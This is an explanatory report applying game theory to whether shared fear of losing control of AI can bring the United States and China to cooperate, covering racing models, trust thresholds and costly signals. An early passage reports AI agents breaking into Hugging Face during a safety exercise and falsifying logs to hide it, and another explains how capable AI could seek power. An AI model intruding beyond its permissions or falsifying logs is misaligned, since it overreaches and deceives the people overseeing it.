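# Whether mutual fear of uncontrollable AI is enough to make the United States and China cooperate

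## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sees AI as central to its rivalry with the other. People in both countries also worry about loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. A system that escaped control in one country could do damage in the other, so the two countries seem to share a danger. Some people therefore hope that fear of this danger will lead the two governments to agreements they would not make out of goodwill.

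In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the strategy of AI competition, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain how people could lose control of AI. An AI system powerful enough to decide the outcome of wars would probably pursue goals on its own, without a person approving each step. Its developers would need to specify those goals correctly, and the system would need to learn exactly those goals, not similar ones. If either step went wrong, a capable system could seek power even if its goal looked harmless, because power is useful for almost any goal. Experts disagree about how hard this is to prevent, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is.

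A milder incident has already happened. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The attack ended, so it was not a full loss of control.

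The claim to be judged is that a shared fear of losing control of advanced AI is enough to make the United States and China reach an agreement without trust or verification. Trust means expecting the other side to keep its word when nobody is checking, and verification means checking whether it does. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, because its dangers and potential gains both look largest.

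### Three meanings of "enough"

Taken literally, "enough" means that if both countries fear uncontrollable AI, they will cooperate. People who defend the claim often mean something weaker, and evidence that would refute the literal version would not refute the weaker ones.

Fear could be a necessary condition for cooperation, meaning that the two governments would reach no agreement without it. This is plausible for agreements that require sacrifices, since a government that saw no danger in AGI would have little reason to slow its own work. It is less plausible for a hotline, which the governments might set up for ordinary diplomatic reasons. Even where fear is necessary, both governments could be terrified and still not reach an agreement.

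Fear could also be a contributing cause, making agreement more likely when combined with other factors, such as the cost of competing, a leader's wish for a summit result, or the ability to monitor the other side. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, may be an example.

The claim that mutual fear is enough to produce cooperation is stronger than the claim that it helps. If "enough" means that fear always produces agreement, one counterexample would disprove the claim, so the fairer reading is that fear usually does so even where trust and verification are missing. An article on the website China-US Focus counts against even that reading. According to the article, both countries recognise dangers such as loss of control in military uses of AI, but these shared concerns have rarely led to practical cooperation.

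Fear can also make a government careful without making it agree to anything. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and that trust between the two countries is "unrealistic and unnecessary" for this work. If he is right, both countries may become more cautious at the same time without any agreement, so their caution would not be evidence that fear had produced one.

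### Four levels of agreement

Whether fear is enough also depends on what the two governments are agreeing to. Agreements can usefully be sorted by what a party could gain by cheating.

**Joint statements** come at the bottom. Two governments declare a shared principle, and neither gains much by ignoring it, because it asks for little that they weren't already doing. In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Following the principle would become much riskier if the two sides turned it into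 detailed rules for weapons, since a party that secretly let machines make faster decisions might then win battles.

**Communication channels** let each side reach the other quickly. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on one, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, both sides would want this line because, as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. A government that ignores a call gains almost nothing and loses the chance to explain itself. It could lie, but the other side doesn't have to believe it. The two sides can also exchange safety methods without giving up much. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),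 Bessent said he expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary.

**Duties to notify** go further, because they require a party to report things it might prefer to hide. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy,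 such as a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident. A party could gain by cheating, because an incident report can reveal what a secret system is able to do. If it stays silent while its rival reports, it keeps its own secrets and learns the other's.

**Limits on development** could give a country the most to gain from cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on the dangers of advanced AI, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. A country that secretly carried on while the other stopped could reach AGI before its rival and gain whatever benefits come from being first, known as the first-mover advantage. Many who favour competing think this advantage would include military dominance.

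"Cooperation" therefore covers very different acts. A joint statement requires governments to agree on wording, and a communication channel requires them to answer when the other side calls. A duty to notify requires a government to hand over information it would rather keep, and a limit requires it to give up a possible lead in the technology it considers most important. A government may be frightened enough to do the first two but not nearly enough to accept a limit.

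### The same fear in two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difficulty with limits precise. Suppose each country can either race, developing AI faster at the expense of safety, or show restraint by keeping to a safer pace. A country defects if it races, openly or in secret, while the other holds back. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so two self-interested players can be expected to settle there.

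In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, which here means racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The numbers below come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The first number in each cell is the American result. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
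|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the United States more in either case, and the same reasoning applies to China. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

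Both governments can fear an AI race and still choose to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first gave mutual racing a value of 2, then lowered it to 1 after arguing that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. The lower value doesn't change what either side should do. Racing remains the better choice whatever the other side does, as long as racing together is still better than holding back while the other side races.

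In the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. The only change in the payoffs is that a side racing alone now gets 2 instead of 4.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so it has no reason to race. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also one, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

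So the result turns on where the fear applies. If a government thinks that a *race* is dangerous but that winning one alone would be splendid, it is in the first table. If it thinks that the *winner* might also lose control of what it has built, the prize itself shrinks and it moves towards the second. Katzke and Futerman argue for the second. The case for racing assumes an AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power. An AI like that, out of control, would endanger the country that built it before anyone else. (They are writing about AI well beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task, which is more than AGI requires.)

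Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, mainly because they doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With a payoff of 3, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival restrains itself, and racing is still better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will restrain itself would therefore race. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint only if the payoff falls below 3.

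Even then, cooperation still depends on trust. In the second table, suppose the United States thinks that China will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman point out that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. The arithmetic is right if nothing else changes, but a second fear, that of the rival, raises the required confidence. If holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, because the other side might then dominate, restraint is better only when *p* is above five sixths.

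Governments do feel this second fear. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, quotes the Treasury secretary expressing it. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which it outweighs the fear of losing control. An American government believes that building the most powerful AI carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system because that carries the lower risk.

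In the assurance game, verification only has to show each country that its rival is restrained, because a country that knows this wants to be restrained as well. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a country that knows its rival is restrained still gains by defecting, so the parties need enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish enforcement from verification because enforcement changes the payoffs by penalizing defection, for instance through severe economic sanctions.

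### Who expects what

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understand the danger can realistically cooperate on limits even with imperfect verification, but the dangers they count include great-power war and the concentration of power at home as well as loss of control. Scher and colleagues also want limits, but they make verification a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Others, including former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire, expect rivalry to prevail. McGuire said the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

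Whether either government is sincerely afraid is a separate question. In another Tsinghua CISS publication, a participant in unofficial talks reports that many Chinese and American experts shared similar concerns, but experts do not set policy. The leaders' statements differ. Before the September summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to a third Tsinghua CISS piece, competition may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

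The claim assumes that the United States and China both fear uncontrollable AI, and concerns only whether that fear is enough to make them cooperate. So when two rivals fail to agree, their failure counts against the claim only if both were really afraid.

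## Single-decision models: how much fear removes the incentive to race

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what a country gets by racing while the other holds back, and fear of losing control lowers that payoff. To find out how much fear removes the incentive to race, we need a model that includes fear as a separate quantity. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built one for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

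### The RAND model

Two countries choose once, at the same time, between racing and restraint. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a benefit *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit *B*, which is still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the restrained country develops it with probability *x*, which is below one half.

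Racing also has a cost, *c*. If either country races, both pay it when AGI arrives. It stands for the catastrophes that haste makes more likely, including loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers, so fear of losing control is only one part of *c*. If both countries hold back, neither pays it. One country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
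|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Race** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. If the rival races, racing too raises that chance from *x* to 0.5. The increase is 0.5 − *x* in both cases, and being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the gain from racing, before counting the danger, is *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) whatever the rival does.

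Racing creates a new danger, and so a loss of *c*, only if the rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, the danger exists anyway, so a country loses nothing more by racing too.

If *g* is larger than *c*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, each side does better by holding back when the other holds back, but still does better by racing when the other races. This is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

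For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3 (all invented numbers), then *g* is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| One country's payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrained | 60 | 60 |
| Racing alone | 66 | 46 |
| Restrained alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both racing | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, both governments know that a race will leave each of them 10 points worse off than mutual restraint. They race anyway, because racing earns each country 66 points instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival races. When *c* is 30, racing alone earns only 46, so a country that is sure its rival will hold back does the same. The change comes when *c* is 16. Below that, more fear makes the outcome worse for both countries without changing what either does.

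The last two rows show that greater fear does not weaken the incentive to race against a rival that is already racing. Racing beats restraint by 50 to 34 when *c* is 10 and by 30 to 14 when *c* is 30. The difference is 16 in both cases, and it would still be 16 if *c* were 1,000.

### How much trust a country still needs

The same table shows how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this threshold; the calculation here is this report's and uses only their payoffs. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Racing gains the country *g* whatever the rival does. Racing brings on the danger, a loss of *c*, only if the rival would have held back, so the expected loss is *pc*. Restraint is at least as good as racing if *pc* is at least *g*, or equivalently if *p* is at least *g*/*c*.

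With *g* at 16 and *c* at 30, a country holds back only if it believes the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 0.53. If *c* is 80, 0.2 is enough. If *c* is below 16, the required probability is above 1, so no amount of trust would help. Fear can therefore replace much of the trust, and two terrified governments might hold back with very little. But the threshold never reaches zero, so a government that is certain its rival will race also races, however frightened it is.

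Abraham and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in words. If both countries come to believe that the risks exceed the first-mover advantage, their incentives favour cooperation, but they can act on those incentives only with robust ways to share information and verify each other's actions. The model's many-round version keeps this requirement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) makes the claim about incentives cautiously, writing that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to his game models "could create conditions for cooperation".

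### When a second racer adds to the danger

The RAND table treats one reckless project as exactly as dangerous as two, an important limitation that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a second racer adds a loss *d*, so that each country loses *c* + *d* if both race. A country facing a restrained rival still compares *g* with *c*, but one facing a racing rival now compares *g* with *d*, the danger its own racing would add. There are four cases.

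| | *d* below *g* | *d* above *g* |
|---|---|---|
| ***c* below *g*** | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: each wants to do the opposite of its rival |
| ***c* above *g*** | Assurance game: each wants to do the same as its rival | Each holds back whatever its rival does |

In the bottom right-hand cell, fear is enough to stop both countries from racing. When *c* = 30 and *d* = 20, mutual racing is worth 10, less than the 14 a country gets by holding back alone, so neither government has any reason to race. Neither needs a treaty, inspectors or a view on whether the other is honest. This is not quite cooperation, since each holds back for its own sake.

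The top right-hand cell is less comfortable because it is a game of chicken. With *c* = 10 and *d* = 20, racing alone brings 66, mutual restraint 60, restraint alone 34 and mutual racing 30. Each country wants to be the only racer but would hold back if it were sure the other would race. Fear may stop one of them, probably the one that believes the other's threats. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it requires a restrained country to be more likely to win than a racer. But chicken can arise without that condition if a second racer adds to the danger.

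A smaller *d* still makes restraint more attractive. If *c* is 30 and *d* is 10, restraint is the better choice once the chance that the rival will show restraint reaches 0.3, compared with 0.53 when *d* is zero.

One reason to expect a large *d* is that a carefully built system ought to be safer, whereas the RAND table has both countries lose *c* even if the restrained one reaches AGI first. Suppose instead that they lose *c* only if a racer wins. With *x* at 0.3, a lone racer creates an expected loss of 0.7*c*. A second racer removes the 30 percent chance of a careful winner, so *d* is 0.3*c*. This exceeds 16 once *c* passes about 53, and each country then stops racing whatever its rival does.

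However, the result depends heavily on the restrained country having a real chance of winning. If *x* were 0.05, *g* would rise to 36 and *c* would have to exceed 720. The result also assumes that the danger ends when a careful country wins, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that catastrophe could come from systems built long after the first AGI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pair of tests to two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, competing to build AI far beyond human ability. Each country has one threshold of fear above which it pauses if its rival pauses, and another above which it pauses even if its rival races. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a pause carries none.

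Three outcomes match the cells above: both countries race, both pause for their own reasons, or each will pause only if it trusts the other. Because one country is ahead, there is also a fourth, in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system makes a pause possible, because neither country can be sure a sprint would succeed.

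Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause look narrow but are widening. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing such systems.

### Fear of one's own project and fear of the rival's

A government that fears uncontrollable AI may fear that its own engineers will lose control or that the other side's will, and these two fears push it in opposite directions.

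In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government accepts a 10 percent risk from its own project to avoid a 20 percent chance that China builds the system. If its estimate of the risk from its own project rises above 20 percent, it stops, even if it has heard nothing from Beijing. It has more reason to hurry if it comes to think that China is more likely to build the system.

If the United States only becomes more convinced that Chinese engineers are careless, its incentive to race does not change, because it already regards a perfectly controlled Chinese system as just as disastrous as an uncontrolled one.

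In the model with *d*, this means that a country is restrained only by the danger its own racing adds, however large the danger that will exist anyway. Tan (2025) builds a theory on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His players choose when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. The catastrophe counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out and each player deploys as if the risk did not exist.

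Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because players behave the same way while the results get worse. He also predicts that accidents short of extinction would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

This does not refute the RAND result because, as Tan explains, the two models describe different moments. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to choose, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. His model therefore corresponds to only the column of the RAND table in which the rival races, where *c* cancels.

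The cancellation also requires total loss to be equally likely whatever the second country does. If its own hurried system would add to the danger, the added danger does not cancel, and we must again compare *d* with *g*. His argument is most convincing for a government that already expects no restraint from its rival and thinks one more reckless project would add little danger.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs rather than the level of fear. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, though it is unclear who would collect if the dispute were between two great powers. The other is to share the prize. In the example with *c* = 10, suppose that the winner must give the loser 20 points, so that *A* is 80 and *B* is 40. The gain from racing falls from 16 to 8, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game even though neither side is more afraid. But the loser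 would have to trust the winner to hand over the points when the winner was strongest.

### Two arguments that the race is an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman argue, without trying to measure *c*, that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing must also accept that *c* is large. That case assumes that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care about survival above all. They grant both assumptions and derive from them three dangers that a country would have to get past to win.

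The first risk of racing is war, because a rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to become useless has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racer avoids this risk only if the rival doesn't grasp what is happening, can't see the project, or thinks it may win the race itself. If the rival doesn't grasp what is happening, there is no race to win. Hiding a project of this size is unlikely to work, and a rival that thinks it may win must be so close behind that the racer has no time left for safety.

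The next danger is loss of control. An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or disrupt slow progress. Control methods are also most likely to fail during a sudden leap, because researchers have hardly any time to adapt them. A country that also avoided losing control would face the third danger, which is that whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one.

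If all this is right, the race is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman give it payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their printed table seems to have the last two reversed. Read in the usual way, it gives 2 to the country that holds back alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text. If the country that races alone gets the 2 instead, restraint is the better choice for a country that sees more than a one in nine chance of its rival holding back.

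That figure is probably too favourable. Katzke and Futerman say a state ranks being at an adversary's mercy as low as human extinction, but in their table it is only one point worse than a mutual race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and change them one at a time until they reach the assurance game.

| Step | Both restrained | Racing alone | Restrained alone | Both racing | Result |
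|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning brings less than they think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Restraint only ties, and only if the rival restrains |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Assurance game |

The second row contains most of their evidence about danger. They describe five ways AGI could lead to catastrophe, and better technical control over AI directly removes only one of them. For example, it would not stop a group from using an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival from starting a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it.

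Despite all this danger, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the danger only when both countries race, which makes it a *d* and not a *c*. Most of their catastrophes could also happen to a country racing alone, and lowering the payoff in that case too could have turned the game into an assurance game without the later steps. They do lower that payoff in the third row, but only a minor part of their reasoning there involves fear, namely that a country that loses control of its AI would not dominate the other.

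The final step, from 3 to 5, is harder to accept as an answer to this report's question because it depends on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of military escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that verification and enforcement would make effective cooperation more likely. Two countries that merely held back, each hoping the other was doing the same, would get few of these benefits. The 5 therefore applies only if cooperation already works, and it is not evidence that fear would bring about such cooperation.

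### How well the premises hold up

Both arguments hold only if the gain from racing is smaller than the danger, so the size of the first-mover advantage matters as much as the fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think this advantage is modest. If AI improves step by step, being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A government that falls behind can also sabotage the leader, or catch up by stealing its model, which AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from doing. In the RAND model, *B* is higher when catching up is easier. If *B* is 60 instead of 20, *g* falls to 8, and even a *c* of 10 is enough for an assurance game.

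Abraham and colleagues require *B* to be positive, which means that the loser still gains something from AGI. People who expect the winner to dominate the world would make it negative. If *B* is −100, then *g* is 40, and the *c* of 30 that previously produced an assurance game now produces a prisoner's dilemma. Officials' beliefs about *B* may matter more than its true value. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response.

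Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger grow together, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent. If *c* were always a quarter of *A* − *B*, it would exceed *g* however large the prize became, because *g* is only a fifth of *A* − *B* when *x* is 0.3. This is a good argument against racing for anyone who expects a sudden, overwhelming advantage. It is less persuasive for a government that expects AGI to bring a useful lead over several years and thinks the danger manageable. For such a government both *g* and *c* are smaller, and Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't show which is larger. They also accept that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through the economy rather than by building it first.

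Their reply also assumes that the winner expects to suffer along with everyone else. A government that trusts its own engineers might put the harm from uncontrolled AI at 10 if it races alone, but at 30 if its rival races or both do. With the earlier numbers, it gets 60 from mutual restraint, 66 from racing alone, 14 from restraint alone and 30 from a mutual race. It is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it greatly fears uncontrolled AI.

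The RAND model also assumes that both countries have the same view of the dangers. Suppose one puts *c* at 30 and the other at 10, with *g* at 16 for both. The less frightened country races whatever the other does. The more frightened one, if it knows this, has to race as well, so the less frightened government decides the outcome for both. Even an assurance game therefore requires enough fear on each side, and each government also has to know that the other is that afraid. Governments may hide their own fear or misjudge the other's, which a model with complete information leaves out.

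Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing opinion polls and open letters by researchers. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop AI far beyond human ability until it is demonstrably safe. This shows that voters are worried, but not what either country's leaders would give up to avoid the danger, which is what *c* has to measure.

Washington may also be too pessimistic about what China is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to build AI far beyond human ability, and urges the United States not to provoke it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise thought in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were still publishing many of their models. They take no position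 on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, since they consider such certainty unrealistic. In a model where both sides choose once and at the same moment, neither can affect the other's choice. But real governments watch each other, so if the United States races because it believes China is racing, it could cause China to start.

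## Models in which each side is unsure what the other wants or fears

Even in an assurance game, a frightened government holds back only if it thinks its rival is frightened too. In the models of a single decision, it mostly knows whether this is so, but real governments have to guess. Each must also believe that the other sees it as frightened.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of doubt. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Washington mistrusts Beijing if it can't tell whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the adversary does, as when American analysts believe a Chinese programme is secretly speeding up when it has slowed down. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or how much it now trusts the other side, as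 when a government has slowed its own programme and doesn't know whether its rival noticed.

In the RAND example where a race brings a loss of 30, a country holds back only if it sees at least a 53 percent chance that its rival will. Suppose the United States is frightened and 60 percent sure that China is too. A frightened China will still race unless it is confident that the United States is also frightened. If the United States thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a frightened China has that confidence, it puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. That is below 53 percent, so the United States races. Two frightened governments may therefore race even if each thinks the other is probably frightened, because one doubts that the other knows it is afraid.

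Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this uncertainty with "normal" players, who prefer peace if the other side is peaceful, and "bad" players, who are always aggressive. If either side thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, both are aggressive, even if both are normal. A government in a prisoner's dilemma counts as "bad" in this sense, however frightened it is.

Moving first can help if the rival sees the move. Suppose China will race if the United States races, and will hold back in response to American restraint only if it is frightened and reads the move correctly. With the same payoffs, holding back first gives the United States 60 if China reciprocates and 14 if it doesn't, while racing gives 30. Holding back is now worthwhile if the chance of reciprocation is at least about 35 percent. If China is as likely to be frightened as not and reads the move correctly nine times in ten, that chance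 is 45 percent and the United States can hold back, but if China reads it correctly only six times in ten, the chance falls to 30 percent and the United States races.

### How a small suspicion can spread

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that even a small doubt about what the other side wants or fears can make an arms race certain.

In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to acquire a new weapon. If only one arms, it gains a small advantage, *m*, and the other suffers a larger loss, *L*. Arming also has a downside, *r*, and each government knows only its own. The downside may be the expense or a leader's reluctance, and for AI it could include the danger that a government thinks its own racing would add. If the rival arms with probability *p*, a government arms whenever *r* is below (1 − *p*)*m* + *pL*.

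Suppose *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, *m* is 1 and *L* is 120. Governments with *r* below 1 always arm. The chance of facing one is only 1 percent, but that is enough to make governments with *r* below 2.2 arm in self-defence. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 2.2 percent, so governments with *r* below 3.6 arm as well. By the tenth round of this reasoning the threshold has reached 25, and by the eighteenth it has passed 100. Every government therefore arms without making any mistake, including those that strongly prefer that nobody does.

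The chain reaches every government if, at every level of *r*, the share of governments at or below that level is at least *r*/*L*, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. It fails if governments with little reluctance are rare enough. If the share below *r* were (*r*/100)² instead of *r*/100, the cutoff for arming would stop rising at about *r* = 1.01, and only one government in ten thousand would arm. If both sides expected an arms race, however, there would still be one.

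The chain also requires each side to be unsure about the other. If everybody knows how reluctant one government is, and *m* is small, a nearly certain peace is again possible. So a government that could prove its own fear might prevent the race without learning anything about its rival's.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that even the most reluctant government would arm against a rival certain to arm. Fear of losing control could make this assumption false. If *L* falls from 120 to 80 in the example, governments with *r* above 80 would rather fall behind than race, and the line stops just below 5. Fewer than one government in twenty then arms, although each government's reluctance is unchanged. The race stops because every government knows that some governments are too frightened to race even if their rival does.

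More dread does not always make conflict less likely. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), a later bargaining model of conflict over territory, Baliga and Sjöström find that the probability of conflict does not fall steadily as conflict becomes more damaging. When conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects aggression. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes each side less aggressive, which gives a bold government a reason to exploit a rival's caution, as in the game of chicken.

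### When talk is enough

Governments can talk before they choose whether to arm. But every government, peaceful or not, wants its rival to hold back, so each has a reason to say whatever will achieve this. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful governments simply called themselves doves and tougher ones called themselves hawks, the arms race would still be certain.

They find another pattern in which talk works. The toughest governments, which will arm whatever the rival does, call themselves doves, and so do the great majority, which will arm only if they are nearly sure that the rival will. The "fairly tough" governments in between call themselves hawks. If both sides call themselves hawks, neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, the toughest governments arm and the others hold back.

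A fairly tough government will admit to being a hawk because it cares most about doing the same as its rival, and sending the hawkish message lets it know exactly what the rival will do. The toughest governments prefer to pose as doves and arm against a trusting opponent. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, a dove no longer has to worry about them, and the chain of suspicion that ran through them breaks. If governments determined to arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

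This is the best theoretical support for a dialogue without verification, and it depends on *m* being small. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on talk do not apply where the perceived first-mover advantage is large, and many officials expect AGI to give such an advantage. Talk also cannot fix faulty warning, where one side mistakes what the other has done. Even when talk works, a peaceful side can still be deceived. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement.

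### Acts that a racer would not copy

A government whose words may not be believed can signal that it wants to cooperate by doing something that a government intent on racing would lose too much by copying. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model of these costly signals, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out and tested that model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

Two states interact over two rounds. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state has the same payoffs except that it gets 2 from exploiting the other and 1 from mutual cooperation. Neither state knows which kind the other is. Both rounds have the same structure, but the stakes in the first can be larger or smaller than in the second.

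A benign state and a hostile one lose equally when exploited, but only the hostile one gives up a gain by cooperating. A benign state will therefore risk some first steps that a hostile one will refuse. If *t* is the chance that the other side is benign, the payoffs imply that the first step must be worth at least 2*t* times the final stakes to deter a hostile state from taking it. When *t* is below one half, a benign state will risk at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times those stakes on the first step.

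| Chance that the other side is benign | Smallest step a hostile state refuses | Largest step a benign state risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concludes that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic supports this, but the bottom row shows that two very suspicious states would have to choose the first step very precisely. The offensive realist school holds that such a step rarely exists in practice, because steps safe enough for a frightened state to take are also easy enough for a hostile one to fake.

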